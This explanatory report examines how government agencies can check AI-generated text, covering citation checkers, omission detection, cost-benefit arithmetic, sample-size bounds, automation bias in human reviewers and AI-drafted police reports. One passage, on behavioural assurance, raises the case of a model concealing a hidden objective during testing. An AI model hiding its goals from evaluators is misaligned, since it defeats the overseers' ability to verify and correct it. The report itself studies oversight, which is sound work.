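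In May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0, which lets staff create custom agents, and began connecting it to the agency's own data. The FDA says human experts verify "all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". That is a lot of checking, since the health secretary told Congress in April that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Athni questions whether the agency will always have enough people to do it, since HHS dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 before rehiring some of them. The FDA's announcement includes no error rate that would help reviewers decide what to check most closely.

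The FDA's cancer drug office is trying prompts that experienced users test against earlier reviews, and staff use the AI's output alongside their ordinary review, according to a meeting summary in Citizen Portal's *FDA outlines AI governance, pilots*. This seems better than a notice telling everyone to verify everything, because testers can compare the output with finished reviews. The new custom agents could make tested prompts available across the agency, or they could leave it with hundreds of untested homemade tools.

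## What can be checked in a generated text, and how much checking is enough

A generated text can cite a source that doesn't exist, or a real one that doesn't support the claim. It can also leave out an important fact, get the law or the facts wrong, or draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. These errors need different checks, which range from nearly instant to hours of work by an expert. An instruction to verify everything, like the one in the FDA's early notices to users of Elsa, doesn't specify what a reviewer should look for.

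### Sources that don't exist

Looking up a reference takes the least effort of any check. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) describes a workflow in which the checker follows the reference's web address or DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication), searches for the title in an index such as Google Scholar, and then compares the authors, year and journal with the record found.

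Software can check references with a high detection rate, meaning the share of errors that a check catches. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested several tools on 3,356 references from real manuscripts, 467 of which were fabricated or wrong in a key detail. The paper's own tool caught 95% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 5% of the good ones. GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught 72% and wrongly flagged 47%.

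When fabrication is rare, even a 5% false-alarm rate means that most flagged references are genuine. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 in 50 survey papers, or 0.14%. At that rate, 10,000 references would include about 14 fabricated ones. A tool as accurate as the best one above would catch 13 of them but also flag about 515 genuine references, which someone would have to check by hand.

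Lookup can also miss the more convincing fakes. İlter's automated search put only five of the 13 fakes in the categories meant to catch fabrications, because the others resembled real titles. Two had the correct identifier of a real paper, with invented authors and an altered title. *GhostCite* (2026) reports much better results. In hand checks, 400 of 400 "valid" verdicts and 392 of 400 "invalid" ones were right. But those citations came straight from language models, and about half were fake. Fakes that reach a published paper are probably harder to spot.

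### Sources that don't support the claim

A working link doesn't show that the cited page supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with citations. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the stated facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. Newer models have since replaced these, and the strict grading counted uncertain cases as failures. More searching made the problem worse. GPT-5.4's score fell from 79% to 17% as the limit on its searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150.

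One reason may be that a model can attach a citation to a statement it didn't get from that source. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites work by van Dort and Heuss, who found that generating a statement and attaching a citation to it are separable processes inside a model.

Software can check whether a cited passage supports a claim, but the result depends on how strict the software is. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that five checkers run on the same outputs gave rates of unsupported citations from about 3% to 18%. On 208 claims that people had already labeled, the most lenient checker caught 54% of the unsupported claims and accepted 90% of the supported ones. The strictest caught 97% of the unsupported claims but accepted only 25% of the supported ones.

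An agency can choose what share of unsupported citations a checker should catch, though catching more can mean more false alarms. Suppose it has 99 citations that people have found to be unsupported, and it wants to catch 90% of such errors. The checker scores how well each source supports its claim. The agency ranks the 99 scores from lowest to highest and flags any new citation that scores no higher than the 90th. Goo and colleagues prove that this catches at least 90% of errors on average if the new errors resemble the old ones. The method doesn't limit the number of false alarms. For a single important claim, it is simpler to open the source and read the passage.

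### Missing facts

To find an omission, a reviewer has to start from the source and look for each important fact in the output. Language models do this poorly when asked only whether anything is missing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made 500 pairs of clinical notes, each an accurate note and a flawed copy, and had model graders score both. When the flaw was an added or altered fact, the graders gave the flawed copy the lower score 79% to 94% of the time. When the flaw was a missing fact, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

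The same weakness appears outside medicine. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewing answer keys for vocabulary questions caught 71% to 86% of wrongly added answers but only 10% to 15% of missing ones.

A model is better at detecting omissions in a note if it first lists the facts in the source and then looks for each one in the note. The better of two such methods in the clinical study still detected only 37% of the notes that had omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones.

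In *OmitEHR*, Lin (2026) trained a detector for omissions on summaries written by clinicians, so that it could learn which facts they usually include. Checking a summary takes less than 20 seconds and costs $0.03 to $0.13, or at most $13,000 for 100,000 summaries. An agency could afford to check every summary this way, but a person still needs to read the record where a missing allergy could kill someone.

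### Wrong law, wrong facts and bad reasoning

A letter can match its source and still be wrong because the source is out of date. An agency can prevent some of these errors without a reviewer. If the law allows 60 days to appeal, an ordinary program can calculate the deadline and insert it in the letter, as long as someone keeps the rule current. An expert is needed to judge whether an exception applies to a particular applicant. The agency can measure how often its experts catch mistakes about exceptions by planting some in test letters.

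Experts' answers can be wrong, as can the old decisions an agency might test a tool against. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge, and found 16 official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

Errors in reasoning are the hardest errors to find. A refusal might quote a real medical report accurately and cite the right rule, then conclude that someone who can sit for an hour can work a full day at a desk. Comparing each sentence with the file won't reveal the problem. The best check is for another officer to decide the case from the file without seeing the draft, but this takes as long as the original decision, so it is realistic only for a sample of cases or for the most serious ones.

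A second AI model could redo the case for much less, but it may make the same mistake. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from three companies on groups of four nearly identical questions. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version of the question.

### When a check pays for itself

Whether a check is worth doing depends on four quantities:

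- p, the chance that an output contains a serious error
- d, the detection rate of the check
- L, the loss from an error that nobody catches
- c, the cost of the check, including time spent on false alarms.

A check pays when

p × d × L > c

and the expected loss that remains is p × (1 − d) × L.

Suppose 2% of refusal letters give the wrong appeal deadline, and each such error costs the applicant $5,000 on average. Comparing a letter with the file and the law takes ten minutes, costs $10 and catches 80% of the errors. The check prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $80 per letter, well above its cost. Over 100,000 letters, the agency would spend $1 million, correct 1,600 letters and still send out 400 with the wrong deadline. Those remaining errors amount to an average loss of $20 per letter, so a second $10 check that caught half of them would just break even.

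For a staff newsletter in which an error costs $20, the same check would prevent only 32 cents of loss, so it would not be worth its cost. Nor would it be worth its cost for the refusal letters if the tool improved until fewer than one letter in 400 had a serious error. Better models are therefore a good reason to check less, provided the agency has measured the error rate well enough to know that it is below one in 400.

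### What the calculation leaves out

The agency pays for the check, but the applicant bears most of the loss from a wrong deadline. If a wrong deadline costs the agency only $200 in complaints and rework, a $10 check saves the agency only $3.20 per letter, so it looks like a waste of money. A manager with a tight budget could skip the check and never see the $5,000 losses.

A more basic problem is that the formula ignores rights. Someone with a legal right to correct notice of an appeal has it even when a mistake would cost little. The formula also gives the least protection to people with the smallest claims. If an error costs an applicant $500, the check prevents only $8 of loss and fails the test, but few people would accept that as a reason to send poorer applicants unchecked letters. It is better to use the formula to decide what to add to a legal minimum than to decide whether to meet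 it. Some trade-off remains, because no check catches everything and the agency has to stop checking at some point.

Two checks may miss the same errors. If each catches 80% of errors, the two together would leave 4% if they worked independently, but 20% if they missed exactly the same ones. Checking a text with a second model from another company may therefore add less protection than it seems to.

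Errors in the letters themselves can also come all at once. An outdated rule in the tool's instructions could put the same wrong deadline in all 100,000 letters. A 2% chance of this has the same expected loss as 2% of letters being wrong at random, but it would do much more harm if it happened. It is also easier to prevent, because reading any ten of the letters before mailing them would reveal the error.

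### The cost of delay

The most serious argument for light requirements is that checking makes people wait. Ten minutes for each of 100,000 letters is almost 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of work for one person. If the agency can't hire anyone, the queue grows. Suppose each applicant waits an extra week, and that week costs them $150 in late rent, borrowing and worry. The check then costs a total of $160 to prevent $80 of loss. Applicants as a group would be better off without it, because the delay affects all of them and the errors affect only 2%.

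Drafts written by people also contain errors. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians write some notes to compare with the AI's. The clinicians' notes contained slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions. While an agency waits for a tool to become nearly flawless, its staff continue to make their own errors.

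This argument is convincing against having a person read every output in full, but much weaker against other kinds of checking. Automated comparisons take seconds. When an error is easy to reverse, the agency can send the letter first and check a sample afterwards. An approval can go out the same day, while a refusal waits for someone to confirm the deadline. Testing the tool before launch causes one delay, instead of adding ten minutes to every case.

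### How often serious errors occur

Asgari and colleagues used GPT-4-32k-0613, a version of GPT-4 from 2023, to write 450 notes from transcripts of medical consultations. Two doctors each compared every note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. At £5 per note for each doctor, the comparisons would have cost about £4,500, a rough guide to the price of a careful system test.

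The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%. They rated 84 of these (44%) as major, meaning that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it. The rate is per sentence, and the notes averaged 29 sentences. Each sentence therefore had about a 0.65% chance of containing a major hallucination. If errors were independent, the share of 30-sentence notes with at least one would be

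1 − (1 − 0.0065)³⁰ ≈ 18%.

A hospital that took 1.5% to be the share of bad notes would be wrong by a factor of about twelve.

The errors weren't fully independent. Of the 84 major hallucinations, 25 came from a single set of 25 notes, produced by a design in which the model first had to break the transcript into separate facts. The team rejected that design. At most 14% of the remaining notes could have contained a major hallucination, and the two best designs had one in 25 notes and two in 25.

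Asgari and colleagues emphasize that 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of omissions. But omissions were much more common, so the notes contained 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations. A hospital that checked only for invented facts would miss most of the major errors. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, and the first prompts they tested came from the company's product.

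In a newer study, *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, mostly in August 2026, and confirmed at least one failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. The figure was 24.8% without invented identities and dates, which a link to the patient's record would often have prevented. These failures include omissions and weren't all major, so the figures can't be compared directly with the 18%.

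Measured error rates depend at least as much on how errors are counted as on the tool. When Fox and colleagues had the same model review the same suspected errors, it confirmed 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes they sampled contained a failure. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies, cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries, where hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Only one of the 30 analyzed the risk to patients. An agency therefore can't take p from a published study with much confidence, and needs to write down what counts as a serious error and test the tool on its own cases.

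### What a clean test can establish

If an agency tests its letter tool on n independent letters and finds no serious errors, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious errors is about 3/n. This is because the chance of finding none, if the true rate is r, is (1 − r)ⁿ, which equals 5% when r is about 3/n.

| Letters tested, all clean | Upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors possible in 100,000 letters | Reading time at ten minutes each |
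|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 10,000 | 5 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 5,000 hours |

Finding no serious errors in 300 letters doesn't rule out 1,000 serious errors in the next 100,000. The true number could be far lower, and the test is still useful for rejecting a bad tool, because one that got 5% of letters wrong would almost never pass. But each further tenfold reduction in the upper limit on the error rate requires reading ten times as many letters.

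The bound also assumes that the readers miss nothing. If they catch only 80% of errors, finding none in 300 letters is equivalent to finding none in 240 perfectly checked letters, and the bound rises to 1.25%. Even with perfect readers, finding one error in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

Random sampling protects unusual cases much less. If 5% of applicants fall under a special rule for veterans, a random sample of 300 letters includes about 15 letters to those applicants. Even if all 15 are free of errors, the agency can't rule out an error rate of 18% for that group. An agency that knows which cases are rare and dangerous should deliberately test more of them.

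### Why tests should repeat questions

A language model can answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time, so a test that asks each question only once can be misleading. Kelly and colleagues at Google built an exam to measure this inconsistency. It has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that differ only in details such as names or layout, and each model answered every question six times.

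The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would get a whole group right, with four attempts at each of its four versions. On that measure, the same five models averaged 86%. If every answer had had the same independent chance of being wrong, the average would have been about 60%, so the errors were concentrated in certain questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right only some of the time. A test that allows one try per question would count many of those unreliable answers as correct.

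Changing the details also affected the results. Among the top 12 models, when a group had any failures, they were usually in only one of the four versions. A letter tool might similarly handle a case correctly but fail when someone lists the same dates in a different order.

These figures don't predict error rates in an office, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had gotten wrong during development, and 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. On text-only groups, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% for consistency. Individual human raters got 91% of the original questions right, less than the best models managed on one try. Still, an agency will use its tool thousands of times, so the gap between one try and consistent success is a good reason to repeat tests.

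For the refusal letters, testers could take 300 old files, make four versions of each with irrelevant details changed, and generate four letters per version, for a total of 4,800. A program could compare the deadlines, amounts and reasons within each set of 16, and staff could read one letter from each set plus any that differed. When calculating the upper bound, testers would still count the 4,800 letters as only about 300 independent cases.

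### Which evidence deserves the most weight

*The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) ranks evaluation methods from basic accuracy scores up to continuous monitoring of a system in use. It distinguishes whether a system works as its designers intended from whether it keeps working for different people and in new settings. The paper is about bias, but the same idea suits accuracy. A vendor's score on general questions would rank lowest, a test on the agency's own old cases higher, and regular checks of random live outputs highest. Only the live checks can reveal that the model has changed or that staff have started using it differently, but they can't replace the earlier tests because errors in live use affect real people.

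The right evidence also depends on the claim. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that testing outputs is often enough for limited claims, such as a bound on how a system performs under specified conditions. Such testing can't prove that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that concealed one during the test would produce the same results as a model without one. They call a safety claim "fragile" if outsiders can't reproduce the check or if the evidence doesn't justify the conclusion. Finding no serious errors in 300 routine refusal letters can support the claim that fewer than 1% of such letters contain one, but the claim that the tool can't hallucinate is fragile however many letters the agency reads.

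*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes classifying government uses by type of risk, sensitivity of the sector and whether an error can be reversed. Xavier hasn't tested the scheme, but reversibility is especially useful for choosing checks because it determines whether an agency can safely act on a text before checking it.

The table below combines reversibility with the arithmetic above. It is an illustration, not any government's rule. An agency with different losses, volumes or staff should choose other numbers.

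| If nobody catches an error | Examples | Test before use | Check of each output | Checks during use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is a nuisance | Meeting notes, staff newsletter | About 30 typical cases | The user reads it | Staff report errors |
| It misleads someone but is easy to correct | Public leaflet, request for a missing document | 300 cases, with repeats and changed details | Software looks up references and compares names, dates and amounts with the records; a person opens the sources for important claims | Staff compare a monthly sample with the sources |
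| It costs someone money, a right or proper care, but the agency can put it right | Letter refusing a benefit, routine visit note | Up to 3,000 cases, with a maximum error rate set in advance | A person compares every reason, amount, deadline or treatment with the source and any relevant rule; software looks for omissions | Another person redoes a random sample without seeing the AI's version |
| The harm is severe or permanent | Summary of evidence for an asylum decision, instructions for a dangerous drug | The same, plus extra tests of rare and dangerous cases | A person reads the full source before seeing the AI's version, then compares the two | The same, with a larger sample and a fixed error rate at which the agency stops using the tool |

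## When human review works as a check

When an uncaught error could do severe or permanent harm, the safest check is for a person to read the source first and then compare it with the AI's version. Few frameworks require anything so specific. Most require human oversight, a human in the loop or a human final decision, and an office can meet any of these requirements with an hour of work or just a signature.

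### Four kinds of review

An officer who receives an AI-drafted refusal letter can review it in at least four ways.

| What the officer does | What this can reveal | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signs it | Nothing about the content | Everything |
| Reads it for plausibility | Garbled text, contradictions, claims that clash with what the officer already knows | Believable errors and almost all omissions |
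| Compares it with the file and the law | Unsupported or misquoted facts, and omissions if the officer starts from the file | Mistakes in the file itself, and some bad reasoning |
| Decides the case again without seeing the AI's version | Any error that makes the two versions differ | Errors that the officer makes too |

Only comparing and redoing reliably test whether the letter is true. A signature makes somebody responsible, which may encourage care, but an officer can sign without reading. Reading for plausibility is a better check than a signature, but language models are very good at producing plausible text. Experts looking for faults can also miss them when they only read. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews found a flaw the researchers had inserted.

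A reader's own knowledge can partly replace the source. Doctors who read a note ten minutes after the visit compare it with a fresh memory, but if they approve the whole week's notes on Friday afternoon, they are mostly checking whether the notes sound plausible.

Comparing an AI draft with its source works best when the source is a closed file. Legal research has no such file, and *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a lawyer must redo the research to find a controlling case that the draft missed.

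### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, makes the fullest case against policies that depend on human review. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and similar papers from around the world. The argument is roughly this:

1. People can't reliably perform the oversight that these policies expect of them.
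2. Requiring it anyway makes flawed tools look safe, and shifts the blame for their errors to the staff who use them.
3. Agencies should therefore have to show that a tool is appropriate, and that the planned oversight works, before they adopt it.

The evidence for the first premise depends on what a policy asks people to do. Twenty of the 41 policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, and an agency can avoid the restriction by adding a person who approves everything. Fourteen, including Canada's directive, emphasize human discretion, but people often accept wrong outputs and overrule right ones. London police judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and so detained more people. The other seven policies call for "meaningful" oversight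 without defining it. They suggest explaining the algorithm to its users and telling them not to depend on it. Explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

Green also gives a reason to expect this problem to last. Agencies usually adopt a tool because it does something better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, even though judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

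On the second premise, Green describes how Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief acknowledged that facial recognition was used but blamed "a horrible investigation", despite also saying the system was wrong 96% of the time. VA's AI leaders took a milder version of this position when they emphasized that clinicians were responsible for how they used the chat tools.

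Green proposes that agencies test the tool and its users together, first with laypeople in a lab and then with practitioners, rather than remove the reviewers. Agencies would publish the results with a written justification, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the tool before anyone used it. None of the 41 policies required such a test, and none of M-25-21's seven practices clearly requires one.

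### Where the argument is weaker

Some of the evidence for the first premise comes from people with little reason to check anything. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and had them judge things like whether a stranger would commit another crime. When experts did a task from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. Green also acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

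People and AI can also do better together than either does alone, but *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis, found that on average the combination did worse than the better of the two. Combinations tended to gain when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. A benefits officer who knows the exceptions to a rule is therefore a good reviewer of a tool that handles exceptions badly. As tools improve, people will outperform them on fewer tasks, and a reviewer who overrules a better tool adds errors.

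Review has worked well for some documents. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, and a reader can notice those more easily than a fluent sentence with the wrong dose.

Weak reviewers aren't enough to establish the second premise either, because review gives false reassurance only if someone treats it as a reason to accept a worse tool. An agency that has tested its letter tool thoroughly loses only some staff time by having officers read the letters too, even if they catch few of the remaining errors. Review becomes dangerous when the agency skips the test because an officer will check the letters. Japan's check sheet comes close to giving agencies a reason to do this, because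 it counts an official's review toward a lower risk.

Green also objects that if a use of AI is unjust even when it is accurate, as critics say of some police surveillance, good human review only makes it harder to oppose.

### From scores to text

Most of Green's evidence is about scores, recommendations and face matches. Some of it carries over to generated text and some doesn't.

The findings on overrides carry over least to generative AI. A judge who doubts a risk score can only replace it with an opinion, because a prediction about one person's future can't be checked in advance. If an officer doubts an appeal deadline, however, they can look it up and correct it. Evidence that people overrule predictions badly is therefore weak evidence that they correct dates badly.

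Giving reviewers access to the source is not always enough, because people can defer to an AI even with the evidence in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

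Other groups are far better at rejecting wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and members of the general public on identification tasks with an AI adviser. When the advice was wrong and the task was easy, the predicted rate of following it was 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. An agency that relied on a detection rate from one of these experiments could therefore misjudge its own staff badly. This is a good reason to accept Green's conclusion even if one thinks the first premise is too sweeping.

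Fluent, confident prose plausibly makes people more trusting than a bare score does, but none of the studies covered in *Augmentation or erosion?* tested this directly. Text also gives a reviewer many more claims to check than a mammogram rating does. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites evidence that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify.

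### Experiments with planted errors

The most direct evidence on reviewing generated text comes from doctors who answer patients' messages. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) with 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area. In a simulation, each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors, and edited the drafts as needed before sending them. On average the physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, and all but one physician sent at least one reply with an error, as Medical Economics reports.

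The sample is small, and the patients were fictitious. Doctors who knew their patients might have caught more. The doctors may also have been more careful than usual because researchers were studying them. Either way, one third is far below the 80% detection rate assumed in the earlier example of 100,000 refusal letters. If officers caught only a third of the 2,000 wrong deadlines, about 1,330 would go out instead of 400. The check would still be worth its $10 in that example, but it would be a poor reason to launch an untested tool.

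Training, the obvious remedy, can still leave substantial error, as a randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues shows. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions.

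The physicians with error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Since only half the cases had errors, the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points. The trial measured the quality of diagnoses, not how often physicians caught the errors. It also can't show how much the 20-hour course helped, because all the physicians had taken it, but most officials are likely to get less training than that.

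*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed its sources, even though they opened any of the sources only 22–28% of the time. The researchers had chosen accurate sources, so glancing at the names may have been enough to help. Relying on the names alone would be dangerous with a real tool, because a respectable source may not support the claim attached to it.

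Taking the reviewer straight to the right passage helps more. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people checked AI answers against documents. Without pointers to the evidence, they often resorted to keyword searches, which find only what the reviewer thinks to search for. Participants judged that the passages selected by the paper's own tool had the right amount of information 82% of the time, and one said that highlighting the relevant sentences "helps a lot". *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) reports that people checked summaries of several documents faster and more accurately when the software arranged the sources to guide them instead of listing them one after another. With either tool, reviewers can still miss information that the AI left out if it is in a document nobody opens.

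A stricter remedy is cognitive forcing, which requires people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Green considers it promising. For the refusal letter, the officer could enter the deadline and the main reasons before the draft appears, and the software could highlight where the draft differs. This takes a minute or two and makes part of the review independent of the AI.

Doctors in ordinary practice correct some generated text. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that they frequently changed names, doses and details of tests. These edits show that the doctors read the drafts, but can't show how many errors they missed.

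*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more encouraging result from a trial with real patients. Notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help were statistically indistinguishable from notes by doctors who did not, which is evidence against doctors copying its output wholesale. But a mostly accurate chatbot would give doctors few errors to copy, so the result doesn't show how they would handle a serious one.

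### Does checking use up the time saved?

The UK's Department for Business and Trade gave 1,000 staff a version of Microsoft Copilot built into their office software for three months in late 2024. The department's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) reports that 300 of them kept usable diaries of their use. Based on their estimates, Copilot saved 1.3 hours per document drafted and 0.8 hours per summary of research. The second figure was 1.6 hours before the evaluators subtracted time spent on outputs nobody used and on tasks staff did only because they had Copilot.

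The evaluators also timed 11 people, some with Copilot and some without, and an analyst marked the results without knowing who had used it.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
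| Analyzing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With so few people, individual skill could easily explain these differences, and the software has since changed. The summaries still illustrate the main difficulty, which is that a reviewer who has to read a whole report to check for omissions would lose much of the time Copilot saved. It saved 29 minutes, presumably in large part because its users didn't have to read the reports so closely. But the people without Copilot wrote less accurate summaries, so an unchecked AI summary might still be better than a hurried human one.

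Some of the reported time savings may come from checking less. In 51% of the diary entries about emails and 48% of those about meeting summaries, staff said they spent less time on quality assurance with Copilot than without it. Less checking may be reasonable for spelling and grammar, but it is less so for a record of what a meeting decided. Only 22% of respondents said they had noticed false or misleading information presented as fact, and those who checked less had less chance of noticing it. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved made staff more productive, though it collected little data on this.

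The department's trial was part of the UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, which covered 20,000 employees in 12 organizations. ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks* gives the average saving as 26 minutes a day, which presumably allows for whatever checking people did. If most of them only skimmed the drafts, comparing three a day with their sources, at ten minutes each, would take 30 minutes, more than the time saved.

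Australia's trial, with more than 2,000 participants from over 50 agencies, had similar results. *Evaluation findings*, the government's summary, reports perceived savings of about an hour a day on summaries, first drafts and searches. It also says that verification and editing "negated some of the efficiency savings", but doesn't quantify the loss. Up to 7% of participants said Copilot added time to their work.

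Medicine has more studies of this question. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In the trials in real clinics, doctors nearly always had to edit the drafts. Many doctors felt less burdened, but measured time savings were inconsistent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study in which errors and unnecessary details in the drafts could give doctors more editing to do.

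Checking therefore doesn't always cancel the time saved, but it reduces the savings most where the tool saves the most reading. To measure the savings accurately, an agency should time the task with the required check included. If summarizing a file takes 42 minutes without AI and 13 with it, and comparing the summary with the file takes another 20, the tool saves nine minutes rather than 29.

### When a review requirement counts as verification

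A review requirement should count as verification only if the reviewers have the source, enough time, the right knowledge and the authority to reject the output, and if the agency has measured which errors they catch.

The officer needs to be able to open the source, meaning the file and the current rule, ideally at the relevant passage. If a hospital deletes the recording of a visit before the doctor reads the note, the doctor can check the note only against memory. The reviewer also has to know that AI wrote the text. In Australia, 61% of managers could not confidently identify Copilot's outputs, so a manager who approves a team's work may not know which documents need the closer check.

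At ten minutes per letter, an officer can compare about 42 letters with their sources in a seven-hour day if they do nothing else. An office that expects 100 letters a day from each officer is in effect asking them to read for plausibility, whatever its policy calls the review.

Reviewers' competence matters most for errors about rules and their exceptions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often. The mammogram experiment shows that experts do this too, so a reviewer's seniority is no substitute for measuring how well they catch errors.

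Staff may have the authority to reject a draft but be discouraged from using it. Green notes that some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval before staff override an algorithm. Such a rule may prevent careless overrides, but it also gives a busy officer a reason to accept a draft if accepting takes one click and rejecting takes a form. Requiring a short explanation for a sample of acceptances would make the effort more equal.

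To measure the detection rate, the agency can plant known errors in drafts and count how many the reviewers correct, removing the rest before any letter goes out. If officers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimated rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 90%. At ten minutes per letter, the test takes a little over eight hours of checking. The agency should count omissions separately, because 80% could come from catching 24 of 25 wrong facts but only 16 of 25 missing ones. It should also run the test at normal workloads and repeat it when the workload or the tool changes.

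If the officers catch only a third of the errors, the review may still be worth keeping. But when the agency decides whether the tool is good enough, it should assume that two thirds of the tool's errors will reach the public.

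## Police reports, asylum files and other case records

Some of the errors that reviewers miss end up in a person's file. An agency can easily underrate the stakes of a police report or a social worker's note because no decision depends on it the day it is written. By the time a prosecutor or caseworker relies on it, the author may have forgotten the event and the recording may be gone.

### Police reports from body-camera audio

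Police departments can buy software, such as Axon's Draft One, that writes the first draft of a report from an officer's body camera audio. The officer must then review and finalize the draft, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025). Supporters expect the software to save time.

The tool can miss anything that isn't said aloud. If a man silently raises his hands while an officer shouts "stop resisting", the audio contains only the shout, and the draft may describe resistance that never happened. The officer was there and can correct the error, which makes them a better reviewer than most, but an officer who used force has a reason to leave it uncorrected.

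California's SB 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 10, 2025, applies to any official police report that AI wrote fully or in part. An analysis of the bill, the California Legislature's *SB 524*, lists three main requirements:

- police must name every AI program they used and disclose in the report that AI helped write it
- the officer who prepared the report must sign to confirm that they reviewed it and that the facts are true and correct
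- the department must keep the first draft.

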